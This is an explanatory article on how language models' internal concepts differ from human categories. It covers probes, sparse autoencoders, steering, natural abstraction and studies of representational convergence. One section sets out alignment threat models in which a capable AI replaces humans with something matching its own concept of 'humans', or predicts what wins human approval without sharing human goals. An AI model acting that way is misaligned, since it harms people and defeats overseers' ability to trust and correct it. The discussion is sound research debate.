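# How language models' concepts differ from human categories, and what that means for interpreting them

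## What counts as a concept in a language model, and how it can differ from a human one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chat systems like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. During training, a model develops internal patterns that group some inputs together and separate others. One pattern may respond to mentions of the same bridge in a dozen languages, and another to verbs in the past tense. Many of these patterns correspond to categories that people use, but others may not. The size of that mismatch matters because researchers mostly rely on human words when they describe what happens inside a model or try to change it.

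Research on this question comes from interpretability, which studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs, and from the psychology of categories, which studies the human categories used for comparison.

### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the embedding as a basic definition that ignores context. It is enough to predict that "pie" often follows "apple", but little more.

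The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the result. Both add their output to the list instead of overwriting it. If h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are what the two modules add at layer k, the list after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

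This running total is the token's activation at layer n. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers, but after a few layers its activations in the two sentences differ. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They don't supply a list of categories. The model learns a grouping when it lowers the prediction error, whether or not people have a word for it. Beckmann and Queloz hold that the model never learns a distinction that never helps prediction. Distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge does help, because different words follow each.

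Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured this pressure in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They followed twelve properties of words, from frequency to part of speech, through the training of two small models, and tracked how sensitive the prediction error was to the part of the activation that carried each property. For 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other, this sensitivity first peaked before the researchers' ability to read off the property improved fastest.

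Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out which groupings to expect in a simplified setting. They used a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, with a 1 wherever that word ever follows that context. Training pushes the model's activations (its internal lists of numbers) towards the main axes of variation in this table, after each column's average is subtracted. On sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the largest axis separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A small model also learned the broad split earlier in training than the finer ones. With more varied text, single axes often had no clear meaning, and recognisable groups such as months or past-tense verbs appeared only when the researchers combined five to seven axes. The derivation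 assumes that activations have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, which isn't true of real models, so it is better at explaining which groupings training favours than at predicting which ones a particular model contains.

### Six words, sorted twice

Take the words "love", "enjoy", "fond", "hate", "dislike" and "tired". Most people who sort them by meaning will make two piles, one for liking and one for its opposite. Now sort them by what comes next. Suppose that in some small body of text only three continuations ever occur, with these (invented) counts per ten uses:

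| Word | "to" | "swimming" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| hate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| enjoy | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| dislike | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| fond | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| tired | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The distance between two words is the sum of the differences between their rows. "Love" is 2 from "hate", 12 from "enjoy", and 20 from "fond". The groups are now love and hate, enjoy and dislike, and fond and tired, each pairing words that express opposite attitudes. A model that only had to predict the next token after these words would have no reason to separate "enjoy" from "dislike".

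A distinction that doesn't affect the next token may still affect later ones. For example, people who enjoy swimming join the club, while people who dislike it stay on the beach, so their attitude starts to matter a few tokens later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training preserves such distinctions. They trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models, on artificial sequences. One consisted of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is random whatever the first was, so a network that only had to predict the next bit could discard the first. The trained network kept this information. Distances between its activations tracked distances between the best possible estimates of the sequence's hidden state (R² of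 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than they tracked distances between next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31).

A model can therefore group the six words in two ways at once, by attitude and by grammar. The grammatical grouping is also familiar to linguists, who have a name for verbs that take "to". Its members look strange together only to someone who expected words to be grouped by meaning.

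### Definitions and tools

Researchers disagree about whether a concept has to make sense to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and need not have a natural human description. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines it as a unit of meaning "that a human recognizes", and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) restricts the term to human-interpretable attributes such as tense or sentiment. The last two definitions exclude concepts without a human counterpart, so this section uses the broader sense, in which a model's concept is an internal pattern that groups inputs together and affects what the model does with them. A human category is a grouping that people share and can usually name.

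A feature is a unit of internal content that researchers extract from a model and try to name. It is usually a direction in the space of the model's activations. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a feature's strength is how far that point lies along the feature's direction. The space can hold far more than 4,000 nearly perpendicular directions, and any one text involves only a few features, so a model can represent more features than an activation has numbers. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many features. This may explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things people regard as unrelated, though researchers disagree about how to interpret such neurons.

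A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen human category from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for labelled examples, fit the classifier on some and test it on the rest. A good score means that the activations contain information about the category in a form the classifier can use. Probing therefore assumes both a category and a form in advance. Most probes are linear, meaning that they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A flexible enough probe can also memorise which words carry which label, so Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a second probe trained on random labels. Even with this correction, the model may not use the information that the probe reads.

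Sparse autoencoders start without a list of categories. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are directions and the f's are strengths. Training penalises the network unless nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. The method can find groupings that nobody thought to test for, but researchers must assume that activations are sums of a few directions. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on the model's output.

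Steering directly tests how a representation affects a model's behaviour. Researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs, or a trained embedding to the input, and watch what changes. In the best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. Steering with a vector relies on one direction capturing the behaviour reasonably well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of test questions about behaviour and personality and found that steering worked more reliably where the training examples all pointed the same way in activation space. Braun attributes the unreliable cases to behaviours that one direction approximates badly. Barez and colleagues point out that even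 if a direction makes a model refuse more or less often, it may be only part of how the model represents refusing, or one of several ways.

### The human side of the comparison

Human categories are a less stable standard of comparison than the word "category" suggests. Items can belong to a category to different degrees, and they also vary in typicality, which is how good an example of the category people judge them to be. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) gave 250 students lists of candidate members for categories such as fruits, tools and sports, and studied why the students disagreed. Some applied the same criterion with different cut-offs, while others used different criteria. Someone who thinks sport is about exertion will consider hiking a better example than darts, while someone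 who thinks it is about rules will consider darts the better example.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. Participants also overestimated how many others shared their view. The researchers estimate that common nouns each have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. Forcing people to choose probably exaggerates everyday disagreement (hardly anyone disputes that a finch is a bird), but the answers reveal differences in the internal structure of concepts that a shared word hides.

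Human categories also vary between languages. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) found in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* that 322 of 1,028 language varieties use one word for foot and leg, and 255 use one for hand and arm. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that the ordinary English words "lunch" and "niece" have no equivalent in some languages. A model whose categories differ from one person's, or from those of English, may still be well within the range of human variation.

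### Five ways to differ

A claim that a model's concept differs from a human category can mean at least five things, and more than one may be true of the same concept. The examples below are simple illustrations unless they cite a study.

A model's concept can have the same boundary as the human one but a different internal structure. A model might separate birds from everything else exactly where people do, but treat the chicken as the most typical bird because chickens appear so often in recipes. Researchers can measure such differences using psychologists' typicality ratings.

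A model's concept can include different things from the human concept it resembles. For example, a pattern that seems to represent "bird" in the first fifty examples may also respond to bats and airliners, since "landed" is a likely next word for all of them.

A model's concepts can be coarser or finer than human ones. A model may have one pattern where English has two words, much as speakers of Belhare use a single word for foot and leg. It may also have several patterns for what people see as one thing, such as separate patterns for "the" in contracts, in recipes and in mathematical proofs.

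A model's concept can hold the same information as a human one in an unfamiliar form, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings express the same temperature in different numbers. For example, a model of a board game might represent each piece as "mine" or "yours", where a human observer would call it black or white.

Finally, a concept may have no human counterpart. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some concepts belonging only to machines. Their example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have reflected a general pattern people had not thought of. This is a conjecture, since AlphaGo could also have found the move by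 searching further ahead with familiar considerations, and AlphaGo is not a language model. Their broader claim, that even concepts in the overlap will turn out to differ on close inspection, is also a premise of their argument rather than a result.

### Different concept, different encoding or faulty tool

When a researcher looks for a human category in a model and does not find it, the model may have a different concept, it may have the familiar concept in a different encoding, or the tool may be at fault. These cases can look the same to the researcher. The standard illustration comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's black and white discs.

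*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of legal moves. Linear probes for the colour on each square did poorly, but non-linear probes, which can compute more than a weighted sum, recovered the board with high accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when it classified each square as mine, yours or empty from the perspective of the player to move. A linear probe for black, white or empty levelled off at 75%, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most likely state.

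The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot get from the model's version to the human one, even though the model has all the information needed. Anyone who saw only the 75% result might have concluded that the model had no proper concept of the board. Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the model uses these directions. When they added the relevant vector to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves had 0.10 errors on average for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change.

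A probe can also miss information by looking in the wrong place. In Shai and colleagues' work with three-bit sequences, the structure was absent from the network's final layer, and they found it only when they analysed all the layers together. Still, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how many forms and locations the researchers tried. Absence would show that the model lacks this human category, but not what it has instead.

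Accurate probes can also mislead. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed nine times out of ten. In one model, among the probes that tied for best accuracy, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. A probe can be influenced by food and still classify service perfectly. Suppose T is 1 for good service and 0 for bad, N is the same for food, and the probe computes T + 0.5N. Every good-service review scores at least 1 and every bad-service review at most 0.5, so the ranking is perfect, even though food contributes a third of the score when both are good. The blend in Klein's probes came largely from their training data and shrank when Klein removed the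 correlation, so it doesn't show that the model itself has a blended concept of food and service.

A feature may lack a label even if it doesn't represent a concept foreign to people. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, or let one absorb cases that belong to another, and the resulting fragments are hard to name. A direction may mean little alone but become readable in combination with others, as with the axes of Zhao and Thrampoulidis. The labelling may also be poor. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that language models, which now write many of these labels, often produce descriptions that are too broad, and that the wording changes with the prompt. Or the feature may be a grouping that people can understand but have never needed a word for. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any machine concept may have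 a description in ordinary language, though it may be long and cumbersome.

Showing that a model has a concept with no human counterpart takes more evidence. Intervening on the pattern should change the model's behaviour, and the pattern should hold up on new inputs and appear under more than one extraction method. People who have studied many examples of the concept should still be unable to tell which new inputs belong to it. Few studies attempt all of this, and Barez and colleagues say researchers have not looked enough for concepts that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category.

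## Arguments over whether models should arrive at human concepts

Language models should end up with much the same concepts as people if the structure of the world they both learn about determines which groupings are useful. But if usefulness depends more on a learner's goals, senses and memory, their concepts may differ no matter how capable the models become. Researchers have defended both views, partly by argument and partly by comparing models with one another.

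### Natural abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, holds that many different kinds of mind would form roughly the same concepts if they learned in the same environment. One of Wentworth's main examples is a box of gas. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows, so detailed knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. This holds for any observer, human or not, so any mind that predicts gases well has a reason to track energy or a closely related quantity, temperature.

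Wentworth and David Lorell have generalised the idea. Someone who knows the bias of a coin learns nothing more about one flip from seeing the others, and half of 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias well. They call a variable with both properties, such as the bias, a natural latent. They proved that if two observers make the same predictions about the flips and one of them uses a natural latent, the other's variables must contain the same information, provided that those variables account for everything the flips have in common.

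The proof covers only the information in a natural latent, so two minds could share one and store it quite differently. It also doesn't establish that everyday categories are natural latents. Temperature may well be one, but "furniture" and "sport" are less obvious candidates. To predict that models will share human concepts, we must also assume that most human categories are natural latents. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous progress on the core problem so far, and that they were now working mainly on finding the next step. They considered it wide open how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment.

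### Do different models have the same neighbours?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used evidence from trained networks to propose that those trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the world that produces them is outside the cave.

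Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best representation available, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised case. If a network learns to tell which observations occur close together, the similarity (inner product) it assigns to observations a and b approaches

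log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for text, so both kinds of network would arrive at the same similarities. Real data break this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that no sentence fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

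Activations from different networks can't be compared number by number, so researchers compare which items are closest to each other in each network. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are cat, wolf and fox in one model, and wolf, fox and horse in another, two of the three match and the score for "dog" is 2/3. The score for a pair of models is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, where chance would give 0.01 and perfect agreement 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

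Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. For unrelated random data, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, gives a score that grows roughly with d/n, where d is how many numbers each activation has and n is how many items researchers compare. Deeper models also tend to score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45,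 while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned whether vision and language models agree even about which items are most alike. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest to a photo of a car may include almost any vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten nearest items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement held steady, however, when they counted the nearest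 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models, and that extending captions beyond 100 to 250 words improved agreement little.

Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Language models agree with one another much more closely. In the same study, six of them ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that training on text leads to similar results, but not that these results match human concepts, because models that all placed bats among the birds would also agree perfectly with one another.

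Models might also agree for less interesting reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models were more similar to one another than trained models were. Part of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design, although CKA's sensitivity to size complicates the comparison. Huh and colleagues themselves note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

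*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not settle what the structure represents. A pattern that responds to both birds and bats might represent birds, with some mistakes, or it might correctly represent "bird or bat". Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem. Comparing two models with the same pattern can't resolve it, but watching how each model uses the pattern in a task might. The paper suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would need such an analysis.

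Some evidence does link convergence among models to a classification people already use. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently trained models of materials organise the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. Chemists developed the periodic table long before neural networks existed, so this is the kind of agreement that natural abstraction predicts. However, the elements follow unusually sharp regularities, and the models are not language models.

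### Translating between embedding spaces

If two models arrange texts in the same way, we should be able to match their arrangements without being told which points correspond, as we could with two unlabelled maps of the same coast. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Unlike the token embeddings described earlier, a text embedding represents a whole passage as a single list of numbers. Search engines use these lists to find passages with similar meanings.

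Jha and colleagues' system, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings without training on any passage embedded by both. It converts each model's embeddings into a shared form and then into the other model's form. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from genuine embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. Jha and colleagues call the underlying claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger than the original hypothesis because researchers must be able to learn the translation without matched examples, but it covers only models trained on the same kind of data for the same purpose.

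To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. Between models with different underlying networks, it was the closest in 82 to 100% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. Results were much worse on medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia passages used in training. Accuracy in translating from a model called Granite to one called GTE fell from 95% to 8%. The average similarity between the translated and correct embeddings barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.85, so the translations were still roughly right but usually too imprecise to identify the correct record. Translations into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were correct at most 35% of the time.

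The medical results may mean that the models arrange medical records differently in detail, as Koepke and colleagues found for images and text, or that vec2vec had too little medical text to learn from. Either way, the experiment compares models that all learned from human writing and that developers built to place similar passages close together. It doesn't measure human concepts. When a reader asked whether the paper supported natural abstraction, Wentworth replied that it was technically evidence but probably irrelevant, since machine learning papers often don't measure what their authors think they measure.

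### Reasons to expect different concepts

The argument that models' concepts should differ from human ones starts from differences in how people and models learn. People use categories to find food, avoid danger and deal with one another, whereas a model first develops them to predict text. A model is also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may benefit from distinctions that are too rare to be worth a person's attention. People have to simplify because they can hold only a few things in mind, while a language model can refer back to thousands of words exactly. And a model trained only on text can learn about tastes and textures only from descriptions. These differences don't prove that the concepts differ, because text is full of human categories and using them is often the easiest way to predict it.

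Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a working program, weakens that last consideration. It can strengthen any pattern that leads to good results, including one that no human author ever described. This can happen in game-playing systems. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The example also slightly supports the other side, since people could learn the concepts once shown them.

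Many different internal codes can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose one layer doubles a certain number and the next layer halves it. The output stays the same, but the distances between activations change, and the nearest neighbours may change too. Huh and colleagues accept that identical behaviour on the training data doesn't guarantee identical representations, and rely on a bias towards simple solutions to explain why representations would still converge. Critics, too, can infer less from low similarity scores, because a model may encode a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form.

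*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay about artificial general intelligence, predicts that advanced systems will keep ordinary perceptual concepts but invent new ones in physics and mathematics, and for specialised activities that people have never organised into concepts. It argues that for everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, there may be no better way to recognise them than by the features people use. It expects new theoretical concepts because people keep replacing their own. Modern physics uses very different concepts from ancient Greek physics, while our concept of a dog has hardly changed.

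Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that models' concepts differ from human ones. They propose creating new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse. New words also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers once called a neuron that tracked whether reviews were positive or negative a "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that it represents sentiment as people understand it. A label such as "sentiment-M", for the machine's version, would remind researchers to check that assumption. A word is also more practical than a long description. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time and couldn't form combinations such as "houseboat".

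They also dispute the view that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They argue that the gap may have seemed to narrow while models were approaching human performance, but that it will widen as models surpass us. They add that small, apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, for reasons nobody can explain. Such responses show that people can't predict everything models do, but not that the models have different concepts. A calculator multiplies far better than people do without having any new concept of number, and an odd reaction to a prompt may just be an error.

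### What follows if natural abstraction fails

The disagreement matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) suggested that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky stems from their different views on natural abstraction, and worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky's view were right.

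If people build goal-pursuing AI systems far more capable than themselves, and natural abstraction fails badly, nobody will be able to translate human concepts faithfully into the concepts those systems use. Developers then couldn't give a system human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it would have no accurate equivalent for the words. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits that concept but is easier to maintain. Interpretability methods would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. The main exception would be goals natural enough to translate accurately anyway. Wentworth says Yudkowsky hopes that corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, might be one.

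In such a world, Wentworth considers a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, but he thinks there is only about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction. He also calls this version of the argument oversimplified. More realistically, a translation would exist but be very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. If natural abstraction holds, the usual approaches to alignment might work.

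Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the 2022 list. He allowed that an AI's concepts might resemble ours where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and that it might well think about electrons. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand", because an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. In his view, human values and corrigibility depend heavily on such concepts. He also guessed that the disagreement was more about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI any intended goal than about concepts. Wentworth answered that they probably can't, so the two agree on that point.

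Other readers asked why a capable AI couldn't understand human concepts alongside its own. The commenter ozziegooen observed that language models already discuss human ideas, and argued that a smarter system should therefore be able to work out what people mean by "company" or "acceptable". Wentworth answered with an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It could predict which sounds would lead a person to approve of its answer without ever using the person's concepts. Another commenter, dxu, explained that this could matter when there is no human overseer present whose real reactions the AI can predict. The question "would a human approve?" then refers only to something inside the AI's own model that may have matched human judgement only during training.

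The quantum example is deliberately far from present systems, and Wentworth was partly arguing for the sake of it. The commenter Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that a model trained on huge amounts of English has a strong incentive to connect its own concepts with those of English speakers. Language models can therefore probably represent human concepts, but even a model that had all of them could act on a different one. VojtaKovarik distinguished an AI that can predict how people would judge an outcome from one that has people's judgement as its goal.

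### What each side predicts

The Platonic hypothesis by itself predicts agreement only among models. It predicts agreement with people only if we also assume that human brains approximate the same representation of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes that assumption explicit and derives tests from it. Models should match recordings of brain activity better if they are larger, trained on a wider range of tasks, or trained on images as well as text. The table extends both positions to other kinds of evidence.

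| Evidence | If concepts converge on human ones | If they diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Stronger models match people more closely, including on which members of a category are typical | Agreement stops at broad categories, or declines as models surpass people |
| Training by reward | Models mostly rediscover concepts that people already have | Models develop useful concepts that people lack |
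| Features inside models | Most unexplained features turn out to be familiar concepts in another form, or faults of the tool | Some remain unexplained under better tools and still affect behaviour |
| Concepts tied to human life | Models represent kindness or effort about as faithfully as physical objects | Differences are larger for actions and values than for physical objects |

Some results would favor neither side. Yudkowsky and Wentworth both expect models and humans to share concepts for predicting the physical world, so finding a human-like concept of temperature in a model would give little reason to prefer either view. Concepts that people find strange at first but quickly learn are also hard to count for either side, because they are evidence against both the idea that models will merely rediscover what we already know and the idea that models' concepts are beyond us.

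## Comparisons with human judgements of category, typicality and similarity

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured human categories by asking people to sort things, rate how typical they are of a category, and judge how alike two things are. Researchers can compare language models with these human judgements, either by measuring distances between a model's internal representations or by asking it the same questions in words. The results range from close agreement with people to almost none, sometimes for the same model.

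### Category boundaries and typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with the results of three classic psychology studies from 1973, 1975 and 1978. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. They include people's ratings of how typical items are of their category. For example, people rated a dress as a typical example of clothing and a Band-Aid as a poor one.

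To see whether a model groups the items as people do, the researchers took each item's embedding, and also its activations at every layer when the item appeared in a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as people had used, without giving it the human categories. K-means starts with a set of centre points, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

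The agreement score is 0 when two groupings match no better than chance and 1 when they are identical. Models averaged about 0.45 with embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. BERT is an encoder, an older type of model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. Chat systems use decoders, which read only from left to right. Encoders still scored higher in comparisons between model families trained on similar data.

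Most of this agreement appears early in training. Across 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly.

The size of the agreement is less certain than these averages suggest. Shani and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its agreement with people, which raises the score. For embeddings, their appendix lists scores of 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.1 for most other models, much lower than those in the main text.

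To measure typicality, the researchers compared the direction of each item's list of numbers with that of its category's name. If a model arranges birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They ranked the items by closeness and compared this ranking with people's ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. With embeddings, the correlation was below 0.2 for most models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets, and BERT-large between 0.25 and 0.38. Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013 which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did better than either, at 0.35 to 0.44. At the layers that best reproduced the human categories, most models' correlations were lower still, and BERT-large's fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. Correlations were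 also weak when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture roughly the right category boundaries but miss the graded structure within them. However, a model that stored typicality in a form their test doesn't measure would also score low. The test gives every number in an embedding equal weight, so two words can be close or far apart for reasons unrelated to birds, such as how common the words are. Llama models also split the average item into about two tokens, whose embeddings the researchers had to average, and this may lower the scores. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma models split these items as rarely as BERT does and still score low. Embeddings are also only the starting point for later layers, so the test doesn't show whether a model works out that robins are typical birds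 when it needs to.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also make a broader claim. They argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, and that people accept "inefficient" categories because these preserve useful detail. Their argument rests on a score for any grouping C of a set of items X:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

A lower score is better. D, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. I(X; C), the complexity, is how many bits of information the name of an item's group provides about which item it is:

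I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) × Σ nₖ log₂ nₖ

Here n is the number of items and nₖ is the number in group k. The weight β sets how much distortion matters relative to complexity, and the main comparison uses β = 1.

Picking out one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items form two groups of four, finding an item within a known group still takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the group's name provides 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the groups have six and two members, three quarters of the items still need log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and the other quarter need 1 bit. The average is 2.19 bits, so the group's name provides about 0.81 bits. Complexity ranges from 0 bits for a single group of eight, which usually has high distortion, to 3 bits for eight groups of one, which have no distortion. The score favours groupings that keep both complexity and distortion fairly low.

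The groups that k-means found in the models scored better than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried. But this comparison favours the models by design, because the distances come from a model and k-means chooses its groups to make them small. People didn't form their categories to do that.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model places eight animals along a line, with robin, sparrow and eagle at 1, and penguin at 5 together with cod, trout, salmon and herring. People would separate the four birds from the four fish, but k-means would put the penguin with the fish. Suppose also that, in people's own sense of similarity, all four birds are at 1 and all four fish are at 5. With β = 1, the scores are:

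| Grouping | Using the model's distances | Using people's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Four birds, four fish | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Three birds, penguin with the fish | 0.95 + 0 = 0.95 | 0.95 + 1.6 = 2.55 |

In the top left cell, the centre of the birds is at 2, so their squared distances from it are 1, 1, 1 and 9. These add up to 12, or an average of 1.5 over all eight animals. Each grouping does much better than the alternative when we use the distances that produced it. Shani and colleagues plot a single line for the human categories and don't state whose distances it uses, but any model's distances would put those categories at a disadvantage.

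Complexity is also a problematic measure because it depends on how many members of each category the psychologists happened to list. The 1975 study has 552 items in ten categories. If the categories were all the same size, their complexity would be log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten groups. Listing 300 birds and only a handful of tools would have lowered the complexity and made human categories look more efficient, even though people's concepts would have been the same.

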